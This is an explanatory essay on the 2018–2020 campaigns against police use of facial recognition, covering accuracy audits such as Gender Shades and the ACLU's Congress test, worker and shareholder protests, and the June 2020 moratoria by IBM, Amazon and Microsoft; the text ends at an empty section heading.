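# TechWontBuildIt and the 2020 Facial Recognition Moratoria at IBM, Amazon and Microsoft

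## Police use of facial recognition and what researchers found, 2016 to 2019

Facial recognition software compares images of faces to decide whether they show the same person. American police forces had used it for years before June 2020, when three companies restricted their sales within four days, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd. IBM left the general facial recognition business, Amazon suspended police use of its service for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until a federal law governed it. The companies had faced growing pressure since 2018 from civil rights groups, shareholders, and technology workers who refused, under the slogan #TechWontBuildIt, to build tools for the military, immigration enforcement and police surveillance. Researchers supplied much of the evidence, and much of the dispute was about what exactly they had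 tested.

### How a face search works

Police investigators usually use facial recognition to identify someone in a picture, often a still from a security camera. This requires a one-to-many search, which is harder than the one-to-one comparison a phone makes when it unlocks for its owner. The software converts the face into a long string of numbers, sometimes called a faceprint, and scores its similarity to the faceprint of every photo in a database. It then ranks the photos by score, so there is always a top match, even if the person is not in the database.

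The confidence threshold is the similarity score below which the software discards a candidate. Raising it produces fewer false matches (two different people reported as one) but also misses more true ones. Each vendor uses its own scale, so scores from different products are not directly comparable, and a score of 95 does not mean a 95 percent chance that the match is right.

The customer sets the threshold and decides what officers see. *About-Face*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes three main options. The system can return a list of candidates above the threshold, which may be empty; a list of fixed length, however poor the scores; or a single best match, which suits cameras that scan a crowd against a watchlist.

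Many of the same products also estimate a person's gender or age, or whether the person is smiling. Gender classification does not compare a face with other faces and cannot identify anybody. The best-known bias studies tested gender classification, and Amazon later made this the center of its defense.

### Washington County and Orlando

Amazon Web Services (AWS) launched an image analysis service called Rekognition in November 2016. Chris Adzima, an information systems analyst at the sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, had already been considering face search. Within days he had moved 300,000 jail mugshots into Amazon's cloud, according to Route Fifty's *How One Law Enforcement Agency Is Using Facial Recognition to Identify Suspects* (2017). Biometric Update's *Washington County Sheriff’s Office using Amazon facial recognition to ID suspects* reports that indexing them took about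 three days.

Police use of Amazon's Rekognition is usually dated to late 2017, when the Washington County Sheriff's Office became the first law enforcement agency known to use it, according to the Daily Herald's *How Amazon's facial-recognition technology is supercharging local police*, a reprint of a Washington Post report from spring 2019. Other agencies had long run searches through specialist contractors, but almost anyone could afford Amazon's service. Washington County paid about $700 to upload its first large batch of photos and then about $7 a month. Deputies logged more than 1,000 searches in 2018, or roughly three a day, though emails obtained by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) mentioned as many as 20 on some days, according to Willamette Week's *Amazon Sold Powerful Facial Recognition Software to the Washington County Sheriff* (2018).

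Some of these searches concerned very small crimes. Hardware store workers reported that a woman had left without paying for an $11.99 tank of welding gas. A detective ran the store's footage through the system, got a possible match and had the woman's license plate flagged. Three months later, deputies stopped her car and handcuffed her.

The search page that Route Fifty described in 2017 returned up to five faces, each with a similarity above 50 percent. The page that Adzima built for deputies left out the percentages. It always returned five faces, because deputies who got no results wondered whether they had done something wrong. At least four of the five faces belonged to the wrong person, unless the jail had photographed the right person more than once. Training consisted of an emailed copy of the policy and a short slide presentation. One slide showed that the system had returned a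 photo of a white man with a beard in response to a mugshot of O.J. Simpson.

The sheriff's office required deputies to find other evidence before charging anyone. Deputies and public defenders told the Post that, as of spring 2019, nobody had challenged an arrest there on the ground that the match was mistaken. But deputies did not have to mention a face search in their arrest reports, and a public records request turned up only nine case reports that did, so a defendant could easily have been unaware of a match to challenge.

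The other police user known in May 2018 was Orlando, Florida, according to Police Magazine's *ACLU Demands Amazon Stop Providing Facial Recognition Tool to Law Enforcement* (2018). Its pilot connected Rekognition to cameras so that the software could compare passing faces with a watchlist in real time, according to TechRadar's *Amazon facial recognition tech is being used by US police departments*. A Washington County detective could take time to examine a flawed list of candidates, but POGO warned that a false match in a live system could lead officers to pursue an innocent person as a dangerous fugitive.

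### Gender Shades and the retest

Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, did more than any other researchers to make accuracy a public issue, though they were not studying police searches. In *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), they tested whether commercial software guessed gender equally well for everyone. The existing test sets were unsuitable because about 80 percent of the people in one and 86 percent in the other had lighter skin. They assembled their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries chosen for their high share of women in parliament and their contrast in skin color. A dermatologist decided the final label for each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale of skin types. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker.

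In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. Overall accuracy was between 87.9 and 93.7 percent, but darker-skinned women, who made up 21.3 percent of the portraits, accounted for between 61 and 72 percent of the errors.

The African portraits were on average worse photographs, which might have explained the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South African members, whose portraits were consistent in pose and lighting and who included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. They found the same pattern in this group, where Microsoft's software got the gender of 23.8 percent of the darker women wrong and made no mistakes on anyone else. The researchers wrote that skin color alone might not explain the errors, since it may go together with face shapes or ways of presenting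 gender that were rare in the companies' training data.

They had sent the results to the three companies in December 2017, two months before publication, and the published paper named all three. In a second paper, *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) examined what happened next. They repeated the test on the same portraits in August 2018 and added Amazon, which they picked because it was selling to police, and Kairos, a small face recognition firm.

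| Company | Darker women, 2017 | Lighter men, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Lighter men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.8% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 0.3% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |

*Share of faces to which the software gave the wrong gender, as measured by Buolamwini and Gebru (2017 columns) and Raji and Buolamwini (2018 columns).*

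All three companies named in the first study had released new versions with lower error rates. Microsoft and Face++ had reduced theirs by a great deal, and IBM by about half. Amazon's error rate for darker women in 2018 was close to those of IBM and Face++ a year earlier. Public naming probably contributed to these improvements, since IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. But nobody had measured Amazon's or Kairos's software in 2017, so we can't tell whether the named companies improved faster than the unnamed ones. The named companies may also have tuned their software to this particular kind of portrait.

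### Twenty-eight members of Congress

The ACLU's test in July 2018 came much closer to police work. Snow (2018), in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, reported that the group spent $12.33 to load 25,000 public arrest photos into Rekognition and search them for every sitting member of the House and Senate, using Amazon's default settings. The software matched 28 members with photos of other people.

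Each of the 535 members was compared with 25,000 photos, for a total of 13,375,000 comparisons. The 28 false matches amount to about two per million comparisons, but they affected about one in nineteen members. The rate per person is much higher because each member's search involved 25,000 chances for error.

False matches become more likely as the database grows. If the same error rate applied to Washington County's 300,000 mugshots, and errors were independent, searches would return an average of about 0.6 false matches each, and nearly half would return at least one. This projection is rough, since security camera stills differ from official portraits, but it shows why a test on a small database understates how often a system will return false matches on a large one.

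People of color made up about 20 percent of Congress but nearly 40 percent of the false matches (11 of 28). Some later coverage misreported the 40 percent figure as an error rate. The error rate was about 10 percent for members of color and 4 percent for other members. The sample is small, but if false matches had fallen on members at random, a disparity at least this large would occur only about one time in seventy.

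Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong setting. A spokesperson told reporters that the default threshold of 80 percent was fine for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals," but that the company guided police to use at least 95 percent, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at AWS, recommended 99 percent in a blog post excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018). Amazon said it found no false matches when it repeated the test at 99 percent on a larger set of photos. POGO pointed out that the company had earlier published an example with a police customer that used a threshold of 85 percent.

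Wood also suggested that the arrest photos might have skewed the result. Gizmodo's *Amazon Accidentally Makes Rock-Solid Case for Not Giving Its Face Recognition Tech* replied that police search exactly this sort of database, in which darker-skinned people are already overrepresented.

Amazon's argument about thresholds was serious, but it would have been stronger if its police customers had followed the advice. In early 2019 Gizmodo asked the Washington County sheriff's office, the only law enforcement client Amazon had acknowledged, which threshold it used. "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold," a spokesperson answered. The office's defense was that it treated results as leads, never as matches, and left the identification to a person. One of its slides showed a correct identification with a score of 96.03 percent, which a 99 percent threshold would have excluded. That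 defense is hard to reconcile with Amazon's argument, because if human review makes low scores acceptable, the ACLU's setting was less unrealistic than Amazon had claimed. An Amazon spokesperson told Gizmodo that police who ignored the 99 percent advice were not using the product irresponsibly.

### Amazon's case against the 2019 audit

Wood responded to Raji and Buolamwini in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He mainly objected that they had tested facial analysis, which guesses gender, and that Rekognition's face matching was a separate feature with different technology and training data. He also complained that they had used an outdated version and had not stated their confidence threshold. He wrote that AWS had run its own gender test on more than 12,000 images across six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy.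 He added that AWS had compared photos from parliamentary websites with a set of a million other images and found no false matches at a 99 percent confidence threshold.

Wood was right on his main point, that guessing gender and recognizing faces are different tasks. Researchers make the same distinction; *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) reviews work on demographic gaps in the two tasks separately. An error rate of 31 percent in guessing women's gender does not mean that 31 percent of police searches for women go wrong. Still, a company whose software does badly on darker-skinned women in one task has some reason to check the other, and the public had only Amazon's word that its face recognition did not have the same problem.

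His remaining objections are weaker. AWS updated the software in November 2018, three months after the retest, so the "outdated" version was the current one when Raji and Buolamwini tested it. IBM's own run of the gender test shows how a confidence threshold can lower a reported error rate. IBM counted only the results in which its software was at least 99 percent confident, and reported an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker women, where Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97 percent. Buolamwini and Gebru had already found that IBM's confidence scores were lowest for darker women, so this kind of cutoff excludes many of the hardest faces. The resulting error rate is misleading unless customers discard the same results. Wood similarly reported zero false matches at a 99 percent threshold without saying how many true matches it missed.

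In spring 2019 artificial intelligence researchers published an open letter that defended the audit and asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police, as some Amazon employees and shareholders had already done. The researchers wrote that Amazon's posts had "misrepresented the technical details" of the work, and that systems like Rekognition needed testing under the conditions in which people would use them. POGO counted 73 signatures soon after publication.

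The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had been independently testing vendors' face-matching algorithms for years, and Microsoft's ranked near the top. Amazon had declined to take part. It argued that nobody could separate Rekognition's search algorithm from the cloud system around it, although a NIST official told the Post that companies with similar products had done so. By spring 2019 Amazon said it was redesigning parts of the system so that it could take part.

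NIST published its study of demographic differences in December 2019. The study covered 189 algorithms, representing most of the industry, but did not include Rekognition. It measured face recognition, so Wood's complaint about gender classification did not apply. In one-to-one comparisons, many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm, and NIST regularly found the highest rates among African American women. Even a rate 100 times higher can be low if the starting rate is tiny, but comparing a face with several hundred thousand mugshots multiplies the chances of a false match, as the many comparisons did in the ACLU's test.

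These figures describe software from 2017 to 2019 and are a poor guide to the error rates of products on sale now. NIST has continued its tests, and results up to 2025 show that the leading algorithms are much more accurate, though false match rates still differ between demographic groups.

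## Campaigns by workers, shareholders and civil rights groups, 2018 to May 2020

The campaign against police use of Rekognition began with public records requests. Amazon listed Orlando and the Washington County Sheriff's Office among its customers, so ACLU affiliates in California, Oregon and Florida asked both governments for their records on the service. The affiliates published the results on May 22, 2018, after six months of work.

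According to the ACLU's *Amazon Teams Up With Government to Deploy Dangerous New Facial Recognition Technology*, Amazon promised Orlando free consulting to build the pilot. It gave Washington County advice from Rekognition's product team and offered to introduce the county to other government customers. The county signed a non-disclosure agreement to see Amazon's plans for the product, then cited that agreement when it withheld documents from the ACLU. One county employee had warned colleagues that the ACLU might see "the government getting in bed with big data." Neither Orlando nor the county produced any record of consulting the public before signing up.

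The same day, the national ACLU, several of its affiliates and 35 other organizations wrote to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, to demand that the company stop providing facial recognition to governments, as the ACLU's *Emails Show How Amazon Is Selling Facial Recognition System to Law Enforcement* reports. Some signers mentioned racial bias, but the main objection was to surveillance, because police could use the service to follow protesters or immigrants through a city. Amazon's later arguments about confidence thresholds did not address this objection, since error-free software would help police track people more effectively.

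On June 18 the ACLU and its allies brought more than 150,000 petition signatures to Amazon's headquarters in Seattle. The ACLU had collected about 60,000 of them, and groups such as Demand Progress and Fight for the Future had collected the rest (SC Magazine, *ACLU to deliver petition requesting Amazon stop selling surveillance technology*). Nearly 70 organizations had by then signed a coalition letter. The campaigners also delivered a letter from shareholders, who warned of "substantial risks for our Company," including to its stock price (ACLU, *Letter from Shareholders to Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos regarding Rekognition*, 2018). The 19 shareholders also feared that Amazon would sell Rekognition to authoritarian governments (Gray, *Amazon Employees Want Jeff Bezos to Stop Selling Rekognition to Law Enforcement*, 2018).

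Amazon responded with a blog post by Matt Wood, who argued that it was wrong to ban a promising technology because bad actors might one day misuse it. The only concession the ACLU could point to was that Amazon no longer recommended Rekognition on its website for police body camera footage, though its policies still allowed that use.

### #TechWontBuildIt

Technology workers had meanwhile won a victory at Google. In an open letter of April 4, 2018, employees asked the company to cancel its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used artificial intelligence to analyze drone footage. The letter eventually drew more than 4,000 signatures, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In tech worker dissent, signs of a broader shift*. On June 1 employees learned that the company would not renew the contract. That day the Tech Workers Coalition, a loose network of activists in the industry,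 wrote in its *Issue 2* (2018) that "collective action can work" and urged workers at Amazon, Microsoft and IBM to organize.

A cafeteria worker and a software engineer had founded the coalition in 2014, according to *The Beginnings of TWC (excerpt from Against Tech Oligarchy)*, a history by two longtime members (Tan and Redwine, 2026). It first helped service staff on technology campuses unionize. Its founders insisted that well-paid engineers were workers too, with interests opposed to management's. This idea was unusual in Silicon Valley, and it gave people at different companies a reason to organize together. Tan, who was organizing at Microsoft in 2018, first met like-minded colleagues in the coalition's online chat rooms.

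In June 2018 the protests spread from military work to immigration. The Trump administration was separating children from their parents at the Mexican border, and critics noticed a January blog post by Microsoft about its work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). According to *An Open Letter to Microsoft*, the company had written that its cloud would help the agency "accelerate facial recognition and identification." More than 300 employees signed a letter against the contract. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, replied that Microsoft supplied ICE with routine services such as email, calendars and messaging, a description that is hard to reconcile with the January post.

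The earliest firmly dated use of #TechWontBuildIt comes from these immigration protests. On June 22, the Tech Workers Coalition wrote in its newsletter, *Issue 5* (2018), that Amazon workers had told Bezos "#TechWontBuildIt" the day before. The slogan does not appear in the coalition's newsletters of June 1 and June 8, both of which celebrated the victory at Google. According to Liberation News, a socialist outlet, the Amazon workers' petition carried the hashtag #wewontbuildit, so the coalition may have adapted their phrase, or both may have picked up one already in use.

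The coalition then used the slogan as the title of two public forums on July 2, one in San Francisco and one in Redmond, Washington, where Microsoft has its headquarters. More than 100 people came to the San Francisco meeting, according to KQED's *In a Direct Challenge to Their Employers, Tech Workers Begin to Organize*. They discussed engineers' power to stop a tool from being built. Many would speak to reporters only anonymously. They said their employers had made them sign agreements not to talk to the press, and one man said his company had threatened to fire him if he talked to reporters again.

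In practice, workers mostly asked management to refuse the work, by writing letters, gathering signatures and picketing. On July 26 Microsoft employees and the civil rights group Color of Change delivered more than 300,000 signatures against the ICE contract, according to Tech Workers Coalition's *Issue 10* (2018). A few individuals went further. In *The case for building worker power at Microsoft*, Liu (2018) mentioned a contractor who said he would end his contract and two employees who were thinking of leaving. But nothing suggests that a group of engineers ever stopped work on Rekognition.

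Google's organizers had often heard the objection that if they did not build something, someone else would. In an interview quoted in Tech Workers Coalition's *Issue 3* (2018), one organizer answered that a refusal at one company encourages workers elsewhere to refuse. Liu similarly concluded that the objection was an argument for organizing the whole industry. Protests spread that summer but did not win similar concessions. Microsoft kept its contract. At Salesforce, a business software company, more than 650 workers asked executives to drop a contract with the border agency. Management kept the contract and gave $1 million to immigrants' rights groups, according to Tech Workers Coalition's *Issue 6* (2018).

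### The letter inside Amazon

The Amazon employees' letter of June 2018 began with the ACLU's disclosure. They posted it on an internal wiki, according to Police Magazine's *Amazon Employees Join ACLU, Investors in Protest of Amazon’s Sale of Tech* (2018), and Gizmodo published the full text. They made three demands:

- Amazon should stop selling facial recognition to law enforcement.
- It should stop providing infrastructure to Palantir, a data analysis company whose software ICE used for detentions and deportations, and to any other partner that enabled ICE.
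- It should adopt transparency measures, including a list of the police agencies that used Amazon's services and an account of how they used them.

The demand about Palantir was new. Workers at Google and Microsoft had asked their employers to drop particular government contracts, whereas Amazon's employees wanted the company to remove a private customer from its cloud because of who that customer's clients were. This was much harder for Amazon to agree to than ending sales of one feature to police, which it could have done without accepting responsibility for everything its cloud customers did.

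In October 2018 an Amazon employee renewed the protest in an anonymous op-ed on the publishing site Medium, whose editors verified the author, according to Business Insider. The employee wrote that more than 450 employees had signed a letter to Bezos a few weeks earlier. In an interview quoted in *450 Amazon employees protest facial recognition software being sold to police* (Carbone, 2018), the employee described Amazon's response up to then as "radio silence." The letter may have been the June letter with more names, or a revised version of it. The summary in Privacy International's *Amazon employees protest Amazon’s failure to adequately consider human impacts* includes the demands about police and Palantir, but the third demand it lists is for more employee oversight of ethical decisions.

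The 450 signatures were few compared with Google's letter against Project Maven, which had about nine times as many from a much smaller workforce. The signers did include senior engineers, according to the ACLU, and some sympathizers were no doubt afraid to sign.

Later that month, the campaigners learned that Amazon wanted ICE itself as a customer. Guliani (2018), in *Amazon met with ICE officials to market its facial recognition product*, reported that documents obtained by POGO showed Amazon employees pitching Rekognition to the agency earlier that year.

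Management finally answered at a company-wide meeting in November. Two workers told Gizmodo that it had screened the questions beforehand and provided no microphones for the audience. One question on the list was about sales to police and ICE, and Bezos passed it to Andy Jassy, the head of AWS. Jassy said Amazon felt "really great and really strongly about the value" of Rekognition, according to the transcript in BuzzFeed News' *Amazon Execs Addressed Concerns About Amazon Rekognition And ICE*. He mentioned its use against human trafficking and in finding missing children. He argued that people could also do evil with computers, and nobody would want to get rid of those. Amazon, he said, would cut off customers who violated its terms of service or anyone's constitutional rights, and would obey any rules the government made.

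An employee told BuzzFeed News afterward that it was hard to trust a safeguard that worked only "post-mortem." The criticism was fair, because Amazon could punish an abuse only if it found out about it, and Washington County's deputies could leave face searches out of their reports.

No comparable campaign against facial recognition is documented inside IBM. The Tech Workers Coalition's blog lists a series on IBM employees who organized from the 1960s to the 1980s, but no posts about a protest at IBM against facial recognition. This is weak evidence that no such protest took place, because the coalition could have missed a small internal petition. Campaigners in 2018 mentioned IBM mainly as a historical warning. The Amazon letter and speakers at the San Francisco forum both mentioned the technology IBM had supplied to Nazi Germany.

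### The shareholder votes

Unlike the employees, shareholders could put proposals to a vote at Amazon's annual meeting, and they submitted two for 2019. One would have barred sales of facial recognition to government agencies, and the other asked for an independent study of its effects on privacy and civil rights. Amazon asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates such votes, for permission to leave both off the ballot, but the commission refused.

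Amazon's shareholders rejected both proposals in May 2019. The proposal to end government sales received 2.4 percent of the votes, and the proposal for a study received 27.5 percent. The gap is unsurprising because large investors often support requests for information but rarely tell a company what it may sell. Bezos held about 16 percent of the stock, so if he voted against the study, roughly a third of the other votes supported it.

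Both proposals were advisory, so even a majority vote would not have bound Amazon (Boghani, 2020, *Amazon Exec Defends Facial Recognition Sales to Law Enforcement*). In May 2020 shareholders tried again with proposals for reports on how customers used, and might misuse, the company's surveillance technologies, but these also failed.

The investors had mixed motives. Natasha Lamb of Arjuna Capital, one of the firms behind the 2018 letter, told BuzzFeed News that she worried about civil liberties, the product's inaccuracy and damage to Amazon's brand. An investor worried about the brand may be satisfied once the bad publicity stops, even if police still use the product.

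### What leverage each group had

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020), published a few months before the companies changed course, gives some of the reasons why workers succeeded at Google and failed at Amazon. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, treats the protests partly as bargaining, in which each side's power depends on how much it can hurt the other by refusing a deal and how well it can withstand the harm itself. AI specialists were scarce in 2018, so they were hard to replace and could easily find other work. Newcomers to the industry could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. In a small British survey, 16 percent of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought harmful, compared with 5 percent of all technology workers.

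Belfield also lists what weakened the workers. Few belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements kept many quiet even after they left. He expected their power to shrink if companies moved from research to applying existing methods, which takes less specialized skill.

Amazon was much further along with Rekognition than Google was with Maven, since Rekognition was already a finished product on open sale. Amazon still needed engineers to maintain it, but could sell it to more sheriffs without any engineer's agreement.

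Belfield's discussion of military work suggests another difference between the Google and Amazon campaigns. He describes employees as having a kind of veto over weapons research when a company needs the agreement of management, government and staff to take it up. Google employees used this power against a new line of work whose contract was about to expire. A veto is of little use against work already under way, such as Amazon's sales to police.

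Belfield adds that companies selling to the public are more sensitive to public opinion than those selling to large clients. Amazon sold to both. Its shoppers could be angry about Rekognition, but AWS sold it to businesses and governments. Revenue from police sales was probably trivial, given how little Washington County paid. Amazon had more to lose from looking like an unreliable government supplier, since it was pursuing a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. That may help explain why it defended police sales so stubbornly, although its executives never gave this reason.

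A second account, Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan's *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, distinguishes three reasons workers think they should have a say: they may be subject to a system themselves, claim control over what their labor produces, or know the system from close up. The Amazon letter rested mainly on the claim to control. Its signers demanded "a choice in what we build, and a say in how it is used." Management never accepted that claim, and Jassy treated the protest as one of the many opinions to be expected among half a million employees.

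In a later book, Tan and Redwine are blunter about the results, writing that companies ignored or dismissed so many appeals to their leaders' consciences that workers lost faith in moral persuasion. Both are committed organizers making a case for unions, but Amazon's conduct up to May 2020 fits their description.

Researchers had a different kind of influence, as members of what Belfield calls an "epistemic community," a group of experts who share an understanding of a problem and a policy aim, and whom decision-makers regard as authorities. Their audits made it harder for Amazon to present its critics as uninformed. Anima Anandkumar signed the researchers' 2019 open letter after leaving Amazon, where she had been principal scientist for artificial intelligence.

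The civil rights groups could appeal to lawmakers, though they could not withhold labor or vote shares. In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own agencies, including the police, from using facial recognition. Somerville, Massachusetts, and Oakland, California, followed that summer. The bans applied regardless of which company made the software, so they also addressed the objection that if one company refused to build it, another would. However, they covered only a few police departments, and not Washington County's.

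Some companies were also becoming more cautious. Google announced in December 2018 that it would not sell a facial recognition product until it had dealt with the dangers. The ACLU (2019) cited this as an example for Amazon in a second coalition letter in January 2019. In April 2019 Microsoft said it had turned down a police agency that wanted the technology in officers' cars and body cameras, though it had agreed to supply a prison. In June 2019 Axon, the largest American maker of police body cameras, followed its ethics board's advice and announced that it would not put face matching on them for the time being.

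Amazon's position hardly changed. In February 2020 Boghani published an interview that Jassy had given the PBS program Frontline the previous September. Jassy said that Amazon had never received a report of police misusing Rekognition and suggested waiting to see "if somehow they abuse the technology." Matt Cagle, an ACLU lawyer, objected that this left it to ordinary people to discover secret searches and complain about them. Boghani gave the example of a Florida man who faced drug charges in 2016, before police are known to have used Rekognition. The man did not learn that a face search had identified him until he questioned the detectives under oath.

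Jassy said in June 2019 that he wished the federal government would "hurry up" with rules. By May 2020, Congress had passed none. Amazon was still selling Rekognition to police and had not published the list of police customers that its employees had asked for two years earlier.

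## The three decisions of June 2020 and the reasons given for them

Amazon was still selling Rekognition to police when the protests over George Floyd's murder began. On May 30, 2020, Andy Jassy, who had defended those sales since 2018, asked on Twitter how many people would have to die before courts and politicians did better. Amazon also declared solidarity with the Black community. On June 3, The Intercept (2020) asked what it could mean to oppose discriminatory policing while selling police discriminatory technology. IBM acted on June 8, Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition on June 10, and Microsoft followed on June 11. The three companies made very different promises, and only Amazon had ever acknowledged an American police customer for its product.

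### IBM, June 8

Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive since April, wrote to five Democratic members of Congress: Senators Cory Booker and Kamala Harris, and Representatives Karen Bass, Hakeem Jeffries and Jerrold Nadler. Four of them had introduced a police reform bill that day. IBM (2020) also sent the letter to the leaders of both parties. Krishna used most of it to ask for a federal registry of police misconduct, changes to the doctrine that shields officers from many lawsuits, and more federal help with vocational training. On facial recognition, he wrote, "IBM no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software."

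He did not explain "general purpose," which, read narrowly, could still allow IBM to build facial recognition for a particular client or task. A person familiar with the matter described a fuller exit in Reuters' *IBM exits facial recognition business, calls for police reform* (2020), saying that IBM had stopped developing, researching and selling the technology in any form and that its visual software would only recognize objects. Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020) reported that IBM would "no longer market, sell or update these products" but would support current clients as needed.

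IBM's exit covered all customers, including private companies, and had no end date. But Krishna described what IBM sold, without promising that it would never return to the business. He condemned mass surveillance and racial profiling with any vendor's technology, but did not oppose police use of facial recognition in itself. He called for a national dialogue on "whether and how" police should use it, and recommended body cameras and "modern data analytics techniques" to make policing more accountable.

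IBM gave up little money. Reuters cited a CNBC report that the business brought in no significant revenue. IBM also trailed its competitors in the field, according to Consumer Reports' *IBM Exits Facial Recognition Business, Citing Concerns Over Racial Bias*. Verdict attributed this to a commercial disadvantage, as IBM had nothing like its rivals' collections of the images needed to train such software.

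### Amazon, June 10

In a four-sentence announcement, Amazon imposed "a one-year moratorium on police use" of its facial recognition technology. It would still let organizations such as Thorn, the International Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and Marinus Analytics use Rekognition to help rescue trafficking victims and reunite missing children with their families.

Amazon's moratorium applied to "use", so on paper it also cut off existing customers such as the Washington County Sheriff's Office, which could have kept searching if Amazon had only halted new sales.

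Amazon left much else unclear. It did not define police, and it did not answer when the Associated Press asked whether the ban covered federal law enforcement, according to a report carried by Courthouse News (2020). The question was obvious because Amazon had pitched Rekognition to ICE in 2018. The exceptions might also have given police indirect access to the technology. *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year* (Vanian, 2020) noted that Marinus Analytics works with law enforcement to find trafficking victims, and Amazon did not say whether officers could receive the results of such searches. Nor did it say how it would detect violations or what would happen when the year was over.

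Amazon's pause did not affect Ring, its doorbell camera business, which had contracts with more than 400 police departments, according to CBS News' *Microsoft workers call on the company to drop its police contracts*.

### Microsoft, June 11

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced in a live interview with the Washington Post that the company would not sell facial recognition to American police departments "until we have a national law in place grounded in human rights." He said that, because of principles it had already adopted, Microsoft was not selling to any at the time. *Under Pressure, Microsoft Steps Further From Facial Recognition for Police* (Bekker, 2020) printed a longer transcript, in which Smith also promised "additional review factors" for other uses of the technology but did not say what they were. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial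 recognition software to police*, an internal committee already decided which customers could buy the technology, using criteria that Microsoft declined to publish.

Microsoft's pledge could last much longer than Amazon's, since it would hold as long as Congress did nothing. It also cost less in lost sales, because Microsoft had no police customers. Smith did not say who would decide whether a law was sufficiently grounded in human rights, so in practice Microsoft would decide. The pledge did not cover police abroad, and it did not mention federal agencies. The ACLU said the following week that Microsoft had refused to say whether it would sell to federal agencies.

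### Microsoft's record

Smith had been asking for regulation since July 2018. His questions to the government that month included whether the law should restrict the use of an unaided face match as evidence of guilt, and how it could prevent racial profiling while allowing beneficial uses (Fortune, 2018). In December 2018 Microsoft promised to be open about the technology's shortcomings but did not rule out sales to police.

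At Stanford University in April 2019, Smith said Microsoft had turned down a California police agency that wanted to run a face scan "anytime they pulled anyone over" (Reuters, carried by Claims Journal, 2019). Microsoft had concluded that officers would hold innocent women and minorities disproportionately often, because the software had been trained mostly on pictures of white men. Smith said the company had also refused to put facial recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that the watchdog group Freedom House rated as not free. Microsoft would not name either customer, so both refusals rest on Smith's word. In March 2020 the company stopped taking minority stakes in facial recognition firms, after a controversy over a deployment on Israel's border with the West Bank (Meyer, 2020, *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*).

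That same month Washington, Microsoft's home state, passed a law that restricted police use of facial recognition. Microsoft had lobbied for the law and celebrated its passage, but many privacy experts told Consumer Reports that it did not go far enough. The Los Angeles Times reported in June that a Washington bill based heavily on Smith's proposals had failed twice, but that was probably a separate, broader privacy bill.

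On June 17, 2020, six days after Smith's pledge, the ACLU released emails between Microsoft and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). It had requested documents from the DEA and the FBI in January 2019 and sued for them that October, according to ACLU of Massachusetts (2020). DEA staff had visited Microsoft's office in Reston, Virginia, in November 2017 for demonstrations of several products, including one that could "identify similar faces, develop a face database," according to BuzzFeed News. Afterward, a Microsoft employee asked about the next step toward a prototype. Another employee asked for a meeting in November 2018, four months after Smith had called for regulation.

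The ACLU's *Emails Show Microsoft Tried to Sell Face Recognition System* states that the DEA piloted the technology, but BuzzFeed News could not tell from the emails whether anyone had built a prototype. The DEA had apparently not bought it by November 2018, partly because it had seen the criticism of the FBI's use of facial recognition. The emails do not contradict Smith's statement about police departments, but they show that Microsoft's sales staff were trying to sell facial recognition to a federal police agency while Smith, the company's president, was warning of its dangers. This explains why the ACLU pressed so hard on the gap in his pledge.

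### What the companies gave as reasons

| Possible reason | IBM | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floyd's murder and the protests | Named Floyd, Ahmaud Arbery and Breonna Taylor | Not mentioned | Alluded to as "a moment in time" |
| Legislation | Praised the reform bill and proposed additions | The only reason given | Made a national law the condition for sales |
| Racial bias in the software | Called for audited bias tests in general | Not mentioned | Not given as a reason |
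| Other companies' decisions | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Acknowledged IBM and Amazon |
| Campaigners or employees | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Low revenue | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

*Reasons in Krishna's letter, Amazon's announcement and Smith's interview.*

Companies have good reasons not to mention some of these factors. Amazon would have invited more demands by crediting its critics, and no company wants to admit that its moral stand required little sacrifice. Silence about a factor is therefore weak evidence that it played no part.

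### The protests and the reform bill

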